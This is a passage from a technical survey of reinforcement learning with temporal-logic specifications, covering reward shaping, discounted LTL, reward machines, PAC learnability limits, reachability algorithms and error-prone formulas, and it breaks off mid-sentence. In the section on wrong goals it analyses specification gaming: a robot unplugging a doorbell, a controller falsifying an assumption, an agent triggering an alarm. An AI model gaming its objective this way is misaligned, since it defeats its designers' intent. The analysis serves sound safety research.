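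Kwon and colleagues keep the reward for progress but adapt the distances. After a fixed number of episodes, the algorithm checks how often the agent completes the task. If the rate is too low, it adds a large number θ to the distance of every monitor state at or behind the furthest point the learned policy reaches. With θ = 100, the distance rises from 1 to 101 for the states after one flag and from 2 to 102 for the starting state, while it stays at 0 for the accepting state. The second flag is then worth 101 times as much as the first, so collecting both earns about 13.9, compared with 0.39 for collecting only the blue one.

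In tests on discrete and continuous environments, this approach generally converged earlier and completed more tasks than the alternatives, which included reward machines with potential-based shaping. But its guarantee is weaker than faithfulness. It guarantees only that the policy gets as far through the monitor as any policy can, and in a random environment a policy can meet that standard while finishing just 1% of the time.

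Jiang and colleagues build a potential from a safety formula. They compute the state-action pairs from which the agent can avoid ever violating the formula and give these a constant potential. All other pairs get a lower potential, such as minus the distance to the nearest safe pair. The formula is only advice. For example, a cleaning robot earns rewards for finding rubbish, and the designer advises it to keep people in view because rubbish tends to appear near them. A robot that always followed this advice would let rubbish pile up elsewhere.

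In experiments comparing shaping with a shield that enforces the same formula, shaping sped up learning on a cleaning task, Cart-Pole and a grid world without lowering final performance. When the advice was right, shaping did no better than the shield. When the advice was wrong, the shaped agent still learned the best policy faster than an agent without advice, while the shielded agent could not learn it. The shield's strict enforcement is still the reason to use it for a property that must never fail.

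### Potentials that change during training

An algorithm can also improve the potential as it learns. Bahrpeyma reviews a theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that allows this if the bonus at step k is

γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s),

where Φₖ is the potential in use at step k. The terms still cancel because the potential that the agent receives on entering a state is the same one that it gives up on leaving.

Many algorithms store old steps and learn from them again later, which makes this condition easy to break. If the program updates Φ(s′) to the newest potential but keeps the old value of Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel. Updating both gives a valid bonus, but the reward then changes slightly after every update, and the theorem does not guarantee that learning converges.

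*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method by Harutyunyan and colleagues for converting any Markov reward into a potential. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this method can change the optimal policy, and proposed a remedy that shrinks the bonus to zero by the end of training. The 2025 paper's method instead corrects the bonus at every step. Bahrpeyma explains that the agent keeps separate estimates for the task reward and the bonus, and the correction ensures that an action that is worse for the task stays worse with the bonus included. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare, the new method kept the benefit of exploration bonuses where earlier corrections lost it. The guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy, and the quality of the correction depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates.

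### Robustness in signal temporal logic

A different approach replaces yes-or-no satisfaction with a degree, so that a near miss scores better than a complete failure. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes quantities such as distance or speed over stated periods. Its robustness value ρ measures by how much a run meets or misses a formula:

- ρ(f > c, t) = f(t) − c
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = min{ ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) }
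- ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) = the highest value of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b
- ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) = the lowest value of ρ(φ, t′) over the same period

Positive robustness means that the run satisfies the formula, and negative robustness means that it does not. For "always keep more than 0 metres from the stairs", the robustness is the smallest distance from the stairs during the run, which is the same quantity used in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Kwon and colleagues credit Li and colleagues (2017) with one of the first reward designs based on robustness, which used a version of LTL for finite runs.

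The policy with the highest average robustness may not be the one most likely to satisfy the specification. Suppose a robot must come within 1 metre of its charger in the next 50 steps. One policy always stops 0.9 metres away, so its robustness is 0.1 in every run. Another reaches the charger in 80% of runs, where its robustness is 1, and gets stuck 1.5 metres away in the rest, where its robustness is −0.5. Its average robustness is 0.7, seven times that of the first policy, although it fails in one run out of five. The choice of units can also change which policy is best. The robustness of a conjunction is the minimum of the robustness values of its parts, so if one part is a distance in metres and the other a battery level in per cent, switching to centimetres can change the ranking.

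### Operators that expire at random

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, give each temporal operator a random deadline. In their geometric LTL (GLTL), an operator stays in force for another step with probability μ and otherwise expires. F φ then succeeds if φ happens before the operator expires, and G φ succeeds if φ holds until it expires. If T is the time at which the goal is first reached and N the time of the first fall,

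value of F goal = E[μᵀ]

value of G ¬fall = 1 − E[μᴺ],

where μᵀ and μᴺ count as 0 if the event never happens.

Littman and colleagues combine the formula with the environment into one larger MDP that gives a reward of 1 for success. In a grid example, the robot had to reach red without touching blue, then reach green. Under the best policy, it went around a blue barrier to reach red, then straight through the barrier to green, since the ban on blue ended at red. The grid's 25 states became 98 in the larger MDP.

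This memory solves a problem that penalties cannot. Suppose an agent must reach a goal without touching a bad state. One action always passes through a bad state once and then reaches the goal. The other reaches the goal cleanly with probability 1 − p and otherwise gets stuck in a bad state forever. The second action is clearly better for the task. With a reward of 1 for the goal, a penalty of r for every step in a bad state and γ = 0.8, it has the higher return only if

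r · (1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

For p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 works. For p = 0.3, no positive penalty works, because the stuck agent incurs the penalty repeatedly while the first action incurs it only once. GLTL counts only the first contact, so it favours the second action for every p below 1.

The random deadline also makes the agent prefer fast success, as Littman and colleagues acknowledge. E[μᵀ] is the discounted return for reaching the goal, with μ replacing γ. So at μ = 0.99, the charging robot again takes the risky shortcut, although the sure route is the best policy for F goal.

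### Discounted LTL

Alur, Bastani and colleagues, in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, object that GLTL has no clear meaning when operators are nested. They study discounted LTL, a logic by Almagor, Boker and Kupferman that gives each trace a value between 0 and 1. Write v(φ, i) for the value of φ from step i on, and λ for a discount factor below 1. A label is worth 1 if it holds and 0 if not, and

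- v(¬φ, 0) = 1 − v(φ, 0)
- v(φ ∨ ψ, 0) = max{ v(φ, 0), v(ψ, 0) }
- v(X φ, 0) = λ · v(φ, 1)
- v(φ U ψ, 0) = the highest value, over all i, of the smallest of λⁱ · v(ψ, i) and λʲ · v(φ, j) for j < i

If p first holds at step n, F p has value λⁿ. If p first fails at step n, G p has value 1 − λⁿ, so late failures lower the value only slightly. Discounting makes LTL learnable from a limited amount of experience, which ordinary LTL is not, but it can reverse a ranking even without random events.

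The pendulum's task is F G up. An upright stretch that begins at step n and lasts m steps has the value λⁿ · (1 − λᵐ), and a trace gets the value of its best stretch. With λ = 0.99, a controller that has the pendulum up after 5 steps, drops it 500 steps later and never recovers scores 0.94, even though it fails the task. A controller that needs 100 steps and then holds the pendulum up forever satisfies F G up but scores only 0.37.

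Discounted LTL also gives contradictory formulas a best policy. No trace satisfies G p ∧ F ¬p, so under ordinary LTL every policy is equally bad. Under discounted LTL with λ = 0.99, the best policy keeps p true for about 69 steps and then makes it false, for a value of about 0.5. A designer who wrote such a formula by mistake would still see a respectable score.

### From discounted LTL to a reward machine

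Alur and colleagues prove that if all operators share the same λ, a reward machine can reproduce the value of any formula exactly as a discounted return with γ = λ. All its rewards lie between 0 and 1 − λ. They build it from the parts of the formula:

1. For a label, the machine pays 1 − λ at every step if the label holds at the first step, and 0 forever otherwise. The payments add up to 1 or 0.
2. For ¬φ, it replaces every reward c in the machine for φ by (1 − λ) − c.
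3. For X φ, it pays 0 once and then starts the machine for φ.
4. For φ ∨ ψ, it runs both machines and tracks the difference between their discounted totals. The rewards still to come after step n are worth at most λⁿ, so once the difference is that large, the machine drops the one that is behind.
5. For F φ, it starts a new copy of the machine for φ at every step and drops the copies that can no longer win. "Until" works similarly.

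The proof also shows that the number of memory states stays finite. For F p, the reward takes a familiar form, 0 until p happens and 1 − λ at every step from then on. Ordinary learning algorithms can therefore maximise the formula's value. The theorem ensures that the reward is faithful to the discounted formula, but the two pendulum controllers show how much the discounted formula can differ from the original.

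The operators must share one factor. If their factors differ, the agent may need to count without limit, which no finite reward machine lets it do. In a counterexample, an agent waits a random number of steps before it enters a room, and then decides how long to stay before leaving for good. The formula F G room ∧ F exit has the factor λ₁ on its first F and a larger factor λ₂ on the other operators. The longer the agent waits, the longer it should stay. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, it should stay about 69 steps after no wait, 127 after a wait of 10 and 203 after a wait of 20.

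### Refining the specification automatically

An algorithm can add detail to the formula instead of changing the reward for a fixed one. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which does this for tasks written in the language SpectRL. These tasks use "then" and "or" to combine goals of the form "reach this region while staying in that one". Each task corresponds to a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are single journeys between them, and the agent learns a separate policy for each edge.

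When a learned policy succeeds too rarely on an edge, AutoSpec samples the policy's runs and tries several changes in turn. Ambadkar and colleagues tested each change in an environment designed to require it.

| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is a trap | Keep only the part that successful runs reached | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest path leads through a dangerous passage | Declare the area around past failures unsafe | 30% | 75% |
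| The journey is too long for one policy | Add a waypoint halfway along successful runs | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is out of reach from some starting points | Keep only the starting points that led to success | 40% | 80% |

If none of these works, AutoSpec looks for a detour through another region of the graph.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined task also satisfies the original one. An agent rewarded for completing the refined task has therefore completed the original task too, whereas a careless bonus does not guarantee this. But the refined task may rule out good policies. If an unskilled agent keeps crashing in a narrow passage, AutoSpec can close the passage, even if a skilled agent could use it safely and has no other way through. No algorithm can find a suitable refinement in every case where one exists, because the general problem is undecidable.

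In a larger test with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from near 0% to about 60% when used with DiRL, an algorithm that explores the edges one after another. With walls and regions placed at random, the success rate rose from about 20% to 60%, and average training time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. With LSTS, which spreads its attempts over all edges at once, the agent never completed the later edges. AutoSpec therefore had no successful runs to compute a refinement from, and the success rate on those edges stayed at 0%.

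## What a finite amount of experience can guarantee

A faithful reward determines which policy is best, but an agent still has to find that policy within a limited number of steps. It may not see enough of its environment in those steps to tell a good policy from a bad one.

### PAC guarantees and convergence in the limit

No algorithm can promise the best policy after a fixed number of steps, because chance events may mislead it. The usual promise is therefore "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The designer picks a permitted loss ε and a permitted failure probability δ. The algorithm has a PAC guarantee for a property if, in every environment and with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs after N samples a policy with

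satisfaction probability ≥ best possible satisfaction probability − ε.

A sample is one step, in which the agent takes an action and sees the next state. N may depend on ε, δ, the property and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues also require N to grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. In Alur and colleagues' slightly different version, the algorithm outputs a new policy after every step, and at most N of these policies may lose more than ε, no matter when they appear.

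Convergence in the limit is a weaker guarantee. It means that, with probability 1, the satisfaction probabilities of the successive policies approach the best possible one, but there is no bound on how long they take to get close. For discounted rewards, there are algorithms with each kind of guarantee.

### Two rooms that look the same

Yang and colleagues base their main result on two environments that an agent can't tell apart until something rare happens. Suppose a robot stands in a room with a red and a blue button. In room A, each press of the red button opens a door to the charger with probability p, and each press of the blue button opens a trapdoor with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. Room B is identical except that the buttons are swapped. The task is F charger. In either room, the robot can succeed with probability 1 by pressing the correct button until it works, however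 small p is.

The proof has three steps.

1. For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the two rooms add up to 1. Some press eventually works, and a press that takes the robot to the charger in one room drops it through the trapdoor in the other. If ε is below 0.5, no policy is therefore good enough in both rooms.
2. As long as no press has worked, the robot's experience looks the same in both rooms. Whatever policy the algorithm then outputs is good enough in at most one of them, so in at least one room the algorithm is right with probability at most 1/2.
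3. All of N presses do nothing with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. In at least one room, the algorithm therefore fails with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2.

This failure probability can be at most δ only if

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, the robot needs about 1,600 samples for p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. Since p can be any positive number, no N is large enough for every room.

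Better exploration would not help, because the proof allows the algorithm to try any action in any state any number of times. A policy with memory would not help either, because the first press that reveals which room the robot is in also takes it out of that room.

### Which goals have a PAC guarantee

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula has a PAC guarantee for all environments if and only if it has a fixed horizon, meaning that for some number H the first H steps decide every trace. Alur and colleagues proved at about the same time that no PAC algorithm exists for safety properties as a class. Yang and colleagues' theorem applies to each formula separately, so it leaves no exceptions. It rules out a guarantee for F charger, the pendulum's F G up, and the patrol robot's task.

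To extend the proof to other formulas, they look for a trace that repeats one pattern forever and whose verdict could still change after any number of repetitions. A robot that stays in room 1 forever satisfies G ¬stairs, but a fall after any number of steps would violate it. A robot that waits forever violates F goal, but a later arrival would satisfy it. They then relabel the two rooms. While the robot presses buttons, its trace shows the repeating pattern. One exit leads to a place where the pattern continues forever, and the other to a place that changes the verdict. For G ¬stairs, the exits lead to a room without stairs and to the staircase.

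Every formula without a fixed horizon has a trace whose success or failure no finite beginning can confirm. If no success could later turn into failure, each success would have a finite beginning that confirms it, and the same is true of failures if none could later turn into success. A fixed number of steps decides any formula with both properties. Yang and colleagues make this precise with a Rabin automaton, by looking for a path from an accepting cycle to a rejecting one or the reverse.

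For a formula with a fixed horizon, they use the product with a finite automaton and pay 1 when the automaton first accepts. An existing algorithm by Dann and colleagues then gives the guarantee. Apart from logarithmic factors, its number of samples grows as

( |S|·|A|·H³/ε² + |S|²·|A|·H⁴/ε ) · log(1/δ),

where |S| counts the states of the product and |A| the actions. No transition probability appears in this bound. A longer horizon is expensive, however. Doubling H multiplies the first term by 8 and the second by 16, even before the automaton grows.

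### Fifteen algorithms in the two rooms

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing methods need more samples when p is small. They combined five reward schemes, including the random-end and two-discount schemes, with three standard learning algorithms. In one of the two rooms, they varied p across five values from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. For each setting, they trained repeatedly and estimated the probability of learning a policy within ε = 0.1 of the best.

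For each p, this probability rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew. The algorithms needed more samples to reach a probability of 0.9 when p was smaller. Results were similar for all fifteen combinations and in a second test on a grid with traps, where the robot often failed to move.

Yang and colleagues' results need not mean that the number of samples grows exponentially in 1/p, although they describe the growth as exponential. They lowered p by a constant factor of about 3.2 from one setting to the next, and their own lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p. The difficulty for a designer is the dependence on p itself, because without knowing p, one can't tell which curve an environment follows or whether 100,000 samples were enough.

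### Deadlines and discounts

A deadline restores the guarantee because it makes rare events unimportant. Suppose p = 0.000001 and the robot must reach the charger within 1,000 presses. Even pressing the right button every time succeeds with a probability of only about 0.001, so with ε = 0.1 either button is good enough. The algorithm can therefore meet the guarantee without finding out which button is which.

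Discounting has the same effect. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for reaching the charger, pressing the right button gives a return of about 0.0001 and pressing the wrong one gives 0. A robot that always presses the wrong button is therefore within ε of the highest return, although it will certainly fall through the trapdoor. This is also why discounted LTL is learnable from limited experience.

Yang and colleagues conjecture that the earlier reward schemes are also PAC-learnable if the designer fixes their parameters. This is plausible for the two-discount scheme, which discounts every step, but it can't be true of the original random-end scheme. For F charger, that scheme's score equals the satisfaction probability for every ζ, so the two-room argument applies unchanged.

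### Knowing something about the environment

A designer who wants to keep the original property can instead supply a fact about the environment. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) gave an algorithm for reachability that needs a lower bound p_min on every nonzero transition probability. Palasamudram and colleagues build on this algorithm and explain how it works.

Suppose the agent has tried an action n times, and a share f of the tries led to the state s′. Except with a small probability δ_P, the true transition probability lies within

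c = √( ln(2/δ_P) / (2n) )

of f. The algorithm uses the cautious estimate P̂ = max(0, f − c) for each next state. These estimates add up to less than 1. The algorithm treats the missing probability as failure when it computes a lower bound L on the value of an action, and as success when it computes an upper bound U:

L(s, a) = Σ P̂(s, a, s′) · L(s′)

U(s, a) = Σ P̂(s, a, s′) · U(s′) + 1 − Σ P̂(s, a, s′)

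For example, if an action led to the goal in 600 of 1,000 tries and to a trap in the other 400, c is about 0.051 for δ_P = 0.01, so the action's value lies between 0.549 and 0.651. More tries narrow the interval, and the algorithm can stop once the interval at the starting state is no wider than ε.

The algorithm needs p_min to handle loops. Suppose the starting state leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a pair of rooms that lead only to each other. Both rooms start with an upper bound of 1, and each keeps the other's bound at 1 forever. The starting state's upper bound therefore stays at 1, although its true value is 0.5. To correct this, the algorithm sets the value of a closed region without a goal to 0 once it is confident that the region has no exit. If every exit has a probability of at least p_min, the chance of missing an exit in n tries of the action that can lead to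 it is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. With p_min = 0.001, about 4,600 tries of each action bring this chance below 1%.

Yang and colleagues note that the algorithm of Ashok and colleagues can also run for a fixed time and report the ε it has reached. That ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

Other algorithms need different facts about the environment. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, the PAC algorithm of Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) depends on a mixing time, the time the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) use an expected conditional distance, roughly the average number of steps to the goal in the runs that reach it. In the rooms with two buttons, both quantities are about 1/p, so a designer who knows either one also knows roughly how long the robot must experiment. An engineer may be able to derive a bound on either quantity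 from a machine's specifications, but someone who sends a robot into an unknown building usually can't.

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025) pursue a different kind of guarantee, one on regret. Regret is the total satisfaction probability that an agent loses while it learns, compared with using the best policy from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of attempts, the average loss per attempt approaches 0. Palasamudram and colleagues object that such an agent may still use bad policies infinitely often. For example, it could use a bad policy on attempts 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever, which is only 1,000 of the first million attempts.

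### Optimal policies in the limit

In 2021, Alur and colleagues knew of no algorithm that converged in the limit for temporal logic in general, and listed the question as an open problem. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* settled it in 2024 with its translation to average reward and a series of discounted problems. At stage k, the method runs a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards with

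γ = 1 − 1/k, permitted loss 1/k and failure probability 1/k².

As k grows, a policy with too low an average reward falls outside the permitted loss. If its average is 0.01 below the optimum, its discounted return is too low by about 0.01/(1 − γ) = 0.01k. At stage 100 that is about 1, while the permitted loss is only 0.01. The PAC algorithm can also fail at some stages, but the failure probabilities 1, 1/4, 1/9, … add up to only about 1.64. So with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on every policy the algorithm returns is exactly optimal.

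Palasamudram and colleagues say this work only guarantees policies whose values approach the optimum, but its theorem for average rewards already gives a finite stage after which all policies are optimal. They fairly criticize the theorem for not relating that stage to properties of the environment, such as its smallest transition probability, and the 2024 paper for having no implementation.

### Guessing the smallest probability in stages

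The staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues learns to reach a goal without any reward. It uses the PAC method with a guess in place of the known p_min. At stage k, it sets the guess p_k, the permitted loss ε_k and the failure probability δ_k to 1/2ᵏ. It then simulates runs, computes L and U, and outputs the policy that looks best.

An early guess can be badly wrong. Suppose p = 0.000001 in the room with two buttons. At stage 5, the algorithm assumes that every exit has a probability of at least 1/32. After about 145 presses of each button without effect, it would conclude with 99% confidence that the room has no exit and give the room a value of 0. At stage 20, the guess is 1/1,048,576, which is below the true p. The algorithm now needs about 4.8 million presses of each button for the same confidence, and a button that works would almost certainly have worked by then. Each stage computes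 L and U afresh, so the mistake from stage 5 does not persist.

Every stage has a valid PAC guarantee once p_k is no larger than p_min. Unless a stage fails, its policy is exactly optimal once ε_k is also smaller than the gap between the best and next-best policies with one fixed action per state. If p_min is 0.001 and the gap is 0.0001, these thresholds are stages 10 and 14. The chance that any stage from 14 on fails is at most

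1/2¹⁴ + 1/2¹⁵ + 1/2¹⁶ + … = 1/2¹³ ≈ 0.012%.

A narrow interval between L and U does not show that the agent has passed these thresholds, because the interval is reliable only if the current guess is low enough. In the button example, the interval at stage 5 would have width 0 and still be wrong.

If all transition probabilities are fractions, Palasamudram and colleagues can bound the gap from below by

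(2D)^(−2·|A|·|S|) · 2^(−2·|S|),

where D is the largest common denominator that the probabilities of any one action need. For 10 states, 2 actions and D = 100, this bound is about 10⁻⁹⁸, which ε_k reaches only at stage 326. The number of simulations per stage is even less practical. The proof bounds the chance of seeing the rarest transition in one simulated run from below by (μp_k/|A|)^|S|, where μ is the share of random actions. For the same environment at stage 10 with μ = 0.1, this is below 10⁻⁴³.

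Palasamudram and colleagues call the theoretical number of simulations "astronomically large" and use a different number in their program, one that grows with the square of k and with the number of states found so far. The program also stops when the interval no longer narrows enough. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the program they tested, though their experiments show how the idea works in practice.

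They ran it ten times on each of nine standard models from a collection for testing verification software. The learned policies settled at a median of stage 2 and a mean of 2.3, and their measured success rates were within 0.01 of the optimum. The bounds L and U took much longer to converge. In the "dining philosophers" model, where processes compete for shared resources, the policy settled at stage 2, but the bounds began to converge only around stage 16. The agent had an optimal policy long before it had any evidence that the policy was optimal. On the largest model, with 27,766 states, it had seen only 3.9% of them.

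Some of these models are easy tests. In six of the nine, the best policy succeeds with probability 1. In "zeroconf", the highest possible probability of success is about 0.00002, so every policy comes within 0.01 of it.

### Learning to reach a goal without a model

The staged algorithm estimates every transition probability, which takes memory proportional to |S|²·|A|. For 10,000 states and 4 actions, that can be 400 million numbers. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, give an algorithm called Quasar that stores only an estimated value and a visit count for each state and action, 80,000 numbers in this case. After action a leads from state s to s′, it updates

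Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ max over b of Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ].

The values of goal states stay at 1, and the values of all other final states stay at 0. This is ordinary Q-learning without a discount factor. The step size α shrinks as the agent repeats an action in a state; for example, α can be 1 divided by the number of tries.

Chang and Bansal rule out the wrong solutions that undiscounted Bellman equations can have by assuming that no end component contains a non-final state. Every run then ends with probability 1, whatever the agent does. Let T(s) be the longest expected time to the end of a run from s under any policy. After one step from s, the expected remaining time is at most T(s) − 1. Suppose the error of every estimate is at most x · T(s) for some number x. An update that averaged exactly over the next states would then reduce the error bound at s to x · (T(s) − 1). Measured relative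 to T, all errors therefore shrink by at least the factor

1 − 1/(largest T).

If the longest expected time is 100 steps, the factor is 0.99. It plays the same role in the proof as γ = 0.99 does for discounted rewards, but it does not change which policy is best. Each actual update uses one random next state, and the shrinking step size averages out this noise. With probability 1, the estimates converge to the true values, and from some time on the policy that always picks the highest-valued action is optimal. The agent keeps taking random actions while it learns, so the policy it follows during learning need not be optimal.

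The room with two buttons meets the assumption, because every button eventually opens something. Its longest expected time is 1/p. Quasar needs no bound on p to converge, but its speed still depends on p. For p = 0.000001, errors may shrink by only a millionth per exact update.

Chang and Bansal tested a plain version and one with backward replay, which waits until a run ends and then updates from the last step to the first. If α is 1 on the first visit, a single successful run carries the value of the goal back to the start. In "firewire", where the goal is at least 76 steps away, the version with backward replay had the correct value within 215 samples. The plain version still estimated the value as about 0 after 280 million samples, although every run had reached the goal.

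They measured when the estimated value of the starting state came within 0.01 of its true value and stayed there, whereas Palasamudram and colleagues had measured when the policy settled. The choice of measure greatly affects the results for the staged algorithm.

| Model | Best probability | Staged: samples until the policy settled | Staged: samples until the value was accurate | Quasar with backward replay: samples until the value was accurate |
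|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij.3 | 1 | 55 | 28 million | 5 |
| rabin.3 | 1 | 453,868 | 930 million | 7 |
| firewire | 1 | 3.4 million | Not within 36 hours | 215 |
| pacman | 0.55 | 10 million | Not within 36 hours | 10,000 |
| csma | 0.5 | 569 million | Not within 36 hours | 10 million |

Quasar with backward replay reached an accurate value on all nine models, while the staged algorithm did so on two. But Chang and Bansal explain the fastest results with a theorem that assumes every final state the agent can reach is a goal. In such a model, every policy succeeds with probability 1, so the test measures how quickly the estimate rises to 1, not whether the agent chooses well. In "zeroconf", Quasar's initial estimate of 0 already counted as accurate and never changed. The results for "pacman" and "csma" are better evidence, because there the algorithm had to learn a value between 0 and 1.

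"Pacman", "csma" and "zeroconf" did not meet the assumption about end components, so Chang and Bansal first merged each end component into a single state. This is a standard step when the possible transitions are known. A robot that can stand still in a corridor, or walk back and forth between two rooms, also violates the assumption, and Quasar cannot find such loops because it keeps no record of transitions. Chang and Bansal name the extension to arbitrary environments as the most pressing next step.

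## When the formula, the labels or the reward state the wrong goal

The guarantees so far are relative to the property the designer wrote down, which may differ from what the designer wanted. The formula can be wrong, or a correct formula can be evaluated on wrong labels. Many designers also write a reward by hand, without a formula.

### Formulas that hold for the wrong reason

Suppose the patrol robot must also answer the doorbell, so the designer writes

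G(bell → F door).

This formula requires nothing until the bell rings. If the robot can unplug the bell before the first ring, it can satisfy the formula with probability 1 without going to the door. Logicians say that a run in which the bell never rings satisfies the formula vacuously. If the only way to the door leads across the landing, a robot that answers every ring eventually falls, and later rings go unanswered. A faithful reward for this formula therefore makes unplugging the bell the best policy.

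The designer can test for this after training by replacing "F door" with "false", which turns the formula into G ¬bell. If visitors used to ring every day but nearly all runs now satisfy G ¬bell, the robot is probably silencing the bell. Adding G F bell to the formula is a poor remedy, because every policy would then fail if visitors stopped coming.

Specifications in GR(1), the fragment that Georgescu and colleagues used for their shields, carry the same risk because they have the form "assumptions → guarantees". A controller can satisfy such a formula by making an assumption false. For example, a pump controller that could trap methane in the mine could break the assumption that methane-free steps recur, and so satisfy the formula without ever clearing the water.

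"Eventually" also sets no deadline. A robot that arrives after a million steps satisfies F goal as fully as one that arrives at once, so a designer who cares about delay has to put a time limit in the formula.

A missing safety clause can go unnoticed for a long time. If the designer of the patrol robot forgets G ¬stairs, the robot must still avoid the stairs on the original floor, because it cannot return after a fall and so cannot keep visiting both rooms. But in a building with a lift, a robot that keeps falling and riding back up still visits both rooms infinitely often, so it satisfies the shortened formula with probability 1.

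### How often people write the wrong formula

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how well people understand LTL. They began the study after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made an error while introducing LTL and nobody pointed it out. They asked students from an applied logic course and researchers who already knew some LTL to translate short formulas into English and short English sentences into formulas.

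| Group | Wrong formulas for an English sentence | Wrong English for a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out a G. In the patrol task, this would turn G ¬stairs into ¬stairs, which only forbids the robot from being on the stairs at the first step. The robot starts in room 1, so every run satisfies the clause, and the task no longer has a safety requirement.

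Another error concerns events that should happen exactly once, like the car's visit to the petrol station. The expected answer was F x ∧ G(x → X G ¬x), but some participants wrote F(x ∧ X G ¬x). The second formula only requires a last visit, so a car that stops for petrol a hundred times and then never again satisfies it.

When reading formulas, many participants thought that x U y allows x to continue forever without y. Nine of the eleven students in the last group made this mistake at some point. A designer with this belief might write "patrol U guard" for a robot that should patrol until a guard arrives, if one ever does. But under the formula, every run without a guard is a failure, so the agent has a reason to make a guard come, for instance by setting off an alarm.

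These error rates are probably higher than those in everyday work. Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had produced many mistakes in an earlier round and asked the students not to use tools that check a formula's meaning. In 18 answers from the first group, the formula was correct for a different but reasonable reading of the English sentence.

### Formulas written by language models

Designers can also ask a language model to translate an instruction into LTL. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, measured how often this works. They generated 897 different random formulas and added rewritten versions of many of them. Fixed rules turned the formulas into English, and three language models paraphrased the results. Five models then translated the sentences back into LTL. A translation counted as correct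 only if exactly the same traces satisfied both it and the original formula.

| Model | Correct without examples | Correct with a few examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% |

Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English sentence mattered less. Some formulas were far more complex than an ordinary task requires, with temporal operators nested up to nine deep. The English wording also caused some of the difficulty. A person checked each paraphrase that no model translated correctly, and these checks led to changes in 29% of the paraphrases. The changes raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points.

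A model can still get simple tasks wrong because it also has to connect the words with the right labels. When Bayat and colleagues turned their formulas into instructions for a robot among coloured regions, the best model's accuracy fell to 48.4%. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found the same weakness in earlier systems. They handled abstract sentences well, but the best of them got only 46% to 60% of complete translations right in three concrete settings.

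Results are better for some other kinds of task. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) had a language model write reward machines for tasks such as collecting objects in a certain order. The machine matched the reference in 114 of 120 runs, and the other six were malformed, which a program can detect. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) collected 450 formulas from six models for 15 requirements in real software documents. The models handled most of the requirements well, but some of the wrong formulas had a familiar condition-and-response form, which makes their errors easy to overlook.

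Automatic checks catch few such errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translation system whose output was grammatical, satisfiable and non-trivial in 86.2% of cases but had the intended meaning in only 27.8%. At least two thirds of the formulas that passed the checks were therefore wrong.

Bayat and colleagues add a human check, in which fixed rules turn the formula back into English and the user confirms the translation. This is promising because participants in Greenman and colleagues' study made fewer mistakes reading formulas than writing them. But the rules translate x U y as "x holds until y holds", which leaves open whether y has to happen, so a user who misunderstands "until" could confirm the wrong formula.

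### Labels that misreport the facts

In a simulated grid, the labels are exact, but a real robot needs a detector, such as a camera with a classifier, to decide whether "at goal" is true. The automaton reads only the detector's output, so the agent maximises the probability that the reported trace satisfies the formula.

Even rare random errors matter over a long run. Suppose a detector wrongly reports "goal" with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of everything else. A robot that stands still has a 63% chance of a false report within 1,000 steps and a 99.3% chance within 5,000. Over an infinite run, the reported trace satisfies F goal with probability 1 whatever the robot does, so a faithful reward may no longer give the robot an incentive to go to the goal. False reports of "stairs" at the same rate would make every policy fail G ¬stairs with probability 1, which leaves the agent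 nothing to learn about safety.

Discounting happens to help with the false reports of "goal". With γ = 0.99, standing still and waiting for a false report is worth only 0.09, while a sure route of 100 steps is worth at least 0.366.

Parac and Ardon use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, as the detector. To allow for its errors, they replace the machine's memory state with a probability for each possible state. Suppose a machine pays 1 when a drawer opens. At a given step the drawer has a 1% chance of opening. The detector reports an open drawer 90% of the time when it is open and 5% of the time when it is closed. After one report of "open", the probability that the drawer is really open is

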